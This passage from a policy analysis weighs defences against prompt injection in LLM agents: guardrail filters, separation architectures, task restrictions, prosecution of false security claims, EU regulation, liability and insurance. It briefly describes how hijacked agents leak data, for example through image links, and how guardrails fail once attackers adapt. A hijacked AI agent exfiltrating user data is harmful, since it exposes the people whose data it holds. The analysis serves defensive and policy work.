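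Prosecution changes what buyers believe. A buyer who expects 10% of attacks to succeed, when 27% do, spends $820,000 a year more than it would have spent on separation. If a case cost the government $2 million and led three such buyers to switch to separation, their combined savings would exceed the cost of the case within a year.

| | Buying guardrails | Funding separation architectures | Prosecuting false claims |
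|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months | Years for new research, less for existing tools | Months or years after the claim |
| Reach | The buyer's own systems | Anyone who adopts the design | Vendors that make checkable claims |
| Reversibility | Easy with good exit terms | Spent money is gone, and rebuilt agents are costly to change back | Orders can last 20 years, but regulators can cancel them |
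| Who pays | The buyer | Taxpayers for research, adopters for lost tasks and computing | Taxpayers for the case, the vendor for its defence and any penalty |
| Who bears the remaining risk | The buyer and people whose data it holds | The same people, mainly from false content in permitted actions | Buyers, who seldom get full refunds |

A guardrail is the only one of the three options that an organisation with an exposed agent can get this month, unless it is willing to restrict the agent. Prosecution reaches the most vendors for the least public money, but it can't protect a customer whose vendor made no security claims.

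### How each option changes the others

Procurement contracts can make misleading security claims easier to prosecute. If a public buyer requires a measured attack success rate, the vendor can't rely on vague slogans, and giving a number it knows to be false could support a fraud case.

Enforcement, in turn, helps honest vendors charge for better products. In the example, a guardrail with a 10% attack success rate prevents $1 million of losses, while one with a 27% rate prevents only $150,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart and thinks each is equally likely would pay no more than the average, $575,000. An honest vendor whose product costs $600,000 to supply would then leave the market, as in the lemons model. If the threat of prosecution stopped the weaker vendor from claiming a 10% rate, the honest one could stay. However, enforcement could also lead developers to publish fewer of their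 failures, which would leave buyers with worse information.

Guardrails may protect a system while it is being redesigned, but they may also delay the redesign. Suppose an organisation needs 18 months to rebuild its agent. A guardrail that works as tested saves it $900,000 during that time, compared with no defence. If attackers adapt from the start, the organisation wastes $375,000 on the guardrail. The greater danger is that managers consider the problem solved and cancel the redesign, which would cost an extra $820,000 a year after attackers adapt.

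*Parallax* (2026) describes how this complacency could arise. In its tests, three current models refused every harmful request, so the rules in their prompts appeared to work, although the refusals came mostly from the models' training. The paper argues that a new attack on the model would leave an organisation relying on those rules with no protection. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies with guardrails redesign their agents later than others. A buyer can reduce the risk of delay by signing an 18-month contract with no automatic renewal and making the redesign a condition of any extension.

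If a government funds research on a safer agent but keeps buying the cheapest guardrail, companies have no reason to turn the prototype into a product. The government could instead announce that, from a certain date, agents that read strangers' text and can send data out must have deterministic checks on what they send. Researchers can also help enforcers, because a respected adaptive test would make a claim such as "blocks 99%" easier to disprove.

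### Filters, redesign or both

Several researchers prioritize redesign. *MATRA* (2026) argues that architectural limits are more effective than detectors, because no current defence eliminates injections and the damage therefore depends on what the agent can do. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* recommends isolated tools as a minimum requirement for agents that handle untrusted text.

*A2AS* (2025), which proposes its own framework, criticises designs like CaMeL for adding delay and using more tokens. It also criticises guardrails for adding delay and for losing effectiveness unless their makers keep updating them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences needed extra computing, and 18 relied heavily on an additional language model. The survey also notes that some defences can't handle tasks in which the agent has to act on what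 it reads.

The best argument for relying on filters alone is that they can be cheap. *PromptArmor* prompts an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions, and reports that this works even with the old GPT-3.5. It was tested on AgentDojo, where other filters also looked strong until attackers adapted.

The SC Media opinion column *Why regulated industries need architectural defenses against prompt injection* recommends both filters and architectural limits. It quotes a LexisNexis product manager who compares filters to a firewall and architectural limits to dividing a network into sections so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. The comparison is sound, although the column mostly praises that manager's own system.

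In the cost model, though, the second layer is worth adding only if it's cheap. Separation leaves only $50,000 of expected losses, so a $400,000 guardrail would cost more than it could save. A small free detector might be worth adding, especially if it catches misleading text that separation lets through and the cost model doesn't count. *A Survey on Agentic Security* mentions one filter that takes about 0.06 milliseconds and uses no extra tokens.

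### Restricting what agents may do

An organisation can also keep agents away from dangerous work, as the cybersecurity agencies of five countries advise. Suppose 100,000 of the million tasks involve both reading strangers' text and taking actions, and all the attacks occur in these tasks. Banning agents from them would prevent the whole $1.5 million loss but give up work worth $1 million. The net gain of $500,000 makes the ban better than no defence but worse than the guardrail as tested.

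Using separation only for the risky tasks would be much cheaper. If the agent lost 7% of them, the organisation would lose $70,000 of work, spend $18,000 on extra computing and still expect $50,000 of losses from attacks, for a total of $138,000. This may be optimistic, because separation handles tasks that involve strangers' text worst. But even if all 70,000 lost tasks in the original example were risky, the total would be $768,000, the lowest so far apart from the optimistic version.

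Tighter permissions can also reduce the harm from each attack. If letting an agent read a database but not change it cut the average loss to $30,000, the organisation would match the guardrail's $900,000 total without buying anything. *MATRA* warns that one restriction is rarely enough. Running an agent's commands in a sealed environment doesn't stop it from leaking data in a message, or through an image link that sends the data to an attacker's website when the image loads on the user's screen.

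### Europe's mandatory security rules

A company can ignore advice and may have little reason to protect outsiders. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act therefore imposes security duties on makers of software and connected devices. They must assess a product's risks before selling it, check third-party components, and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027.

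According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July rules out basing a risk assessment on cost or commercial strategy. Under that guidance, a maker couldn't justify a weak agent with a cost model like the one above. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For an email agent, that could mean adopting a separation architecture or removing the send-mail tool. The guidance also calls for makers to review their tests as threats change, so repeating the same static test every year wouldn't be enough.

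Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the rule that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where the risk assessment shows that the rule applies. If prompt injection in general counts as such a vulnerability, a strict reading would keep almost every agent off the market. Regulators are more likely to ask whether an attacker could do serious damage with a particular product. When a requirement doesn't fit a product, the Act's preamble also allows makers to limit the product's intended use to trusted environments or warn users about the risk.

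The Act's main gap is that it usually doesn't cover software that runs only on a provider's computers, so an agent that people use through a website may not be covered. A coding assistant they install is covered if its maker sells it commercially, and so is any of the maker's own cloud services that the assistant depends on.

Makers have had to report incidents since 11 September 2026. A maker has 24 hours to send a first warning after learning that criminals are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and 72 hours to give more detail. A researcher's good-faith discovery doesn't trigger the duty. Makers must also report severe incidents within 24 hours, and the preamble gives malicious code in a company's update channel as an example. A break-in like the one at Cline could therefore count as one, even though the vulnerable agent was an internal tool.

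Industry has supported some limits on these duties. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create heavy paperwork. The concern is reasonable because a company that must recertify its product after every fix may release fewer fixes.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. An indirect injection is such an attempt. But high-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, so the rule doesn't cover an ordinary email assistant. The article also requires makers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but not its attack success rate.

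These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. The delay gives standards writers time to specify adaptive tests, but buyers in these areas have to rely on contracts in the meantime. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will generally also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

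### Liability for defective software

Liability can change a company's decision without a regulator choosing the defence. Suppose outsiders bear half of the $50,000 loss from each attack. The company's own cost is $750,000 with no defence, $905,000 with separation and $1.075 million with a guardrail that attackers have adapted to. It will choose no defence, although separation would cut the total cost, including outsiders' losses, from $1.5 million to $930,000. If it had to compensate the outsiders, it would choose separation.

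The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a partial step toward this. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including cloud software, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a criminal was also to blame.

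Several provisions could help the victim of an injection. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its cybersecurity and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. A guardrail that misses an attack could count as such a failure, although one miss wouldn't automatically make it defective. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. From late 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could lead to this presumption. A court can also presume a defect that is probable but too technically complex to prove.

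A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This will be difficult for prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, so it doesn't help a maker that knew about a weakness but had no complete fix. Makers have some protection against being judged in hindsight. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so pointing to a competitor's separation architecture would not be enough to win a case.

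The directive's biggest limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of personal data files. If an injected agent deletes someone's family photos, they may have a claim. If it leaks their inbox or sends their savings to a thief, the directive probably won't help, though privacy or contract law might.

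The law firm Reed Smith expects more lawsuits under the new rules, partly because groups of consumers can sue together. The directive allows a small software company to agree with a larger one that the larger company won't pass compensation costs on to it. A guardrail start-up could use such an agreement to survive a claim against a customer that built the start-up's detector into an agent, but the start-up would then have less reason to improve the detector.

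### Insurance

Insurance could reward companies that stop attacks, although it doesn't stop attacks itself. Suppose an insurer charges 30% more than the losses it expects to pay. Full cover would cost $1.95 million with no defence, $650,000 with the guardrail as tested and $65,000 with separation. Including the cost of each defence, the total is $1.05 million for the guardrail and $945,000 for separation. Insurance makes separation the cheaper option because the insurer's markup applies to a smaller expected loss.

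This works only if insurers can measure how safe an agent is, but Claims Journal reports that there is relatively little data on AI-driven claims. Many cyber policies are also written for losses that start with unauthorised access, while a hijacked agent may use access its owner deliberately gave it. Insurers are mostly clarifying their policy wording rather than excluding AI, though some are discussing targeted exclusions.

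*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the 26 expressly covered or excluded the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, though some advertised cover for particular losses it can cause. The researchers conclude that buying insurance is no substitute for removing one of the three. They also warn that advertised cover may differ from what a policy pays. They note that policies generally exclude deliberate misrepresentation, so a vendor can't count on insurance to pay for its own AI washing.

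Companies can now buy separate insurance for AI risks. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover in several types of policy at once, so a company may have no single policy that covers the whole loss.

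The hardest risk to insure is an attack that works on many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, costing $50 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the clients use the same model and one attack defeats every agent, the expected cost is still $50 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion. That is about a third of the value of the cyber insurance market last year. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of accumulated loss across insurers' clients. A shared guardrail would have the same weakness, but limiting each agent's permissions would make every claim smaller.
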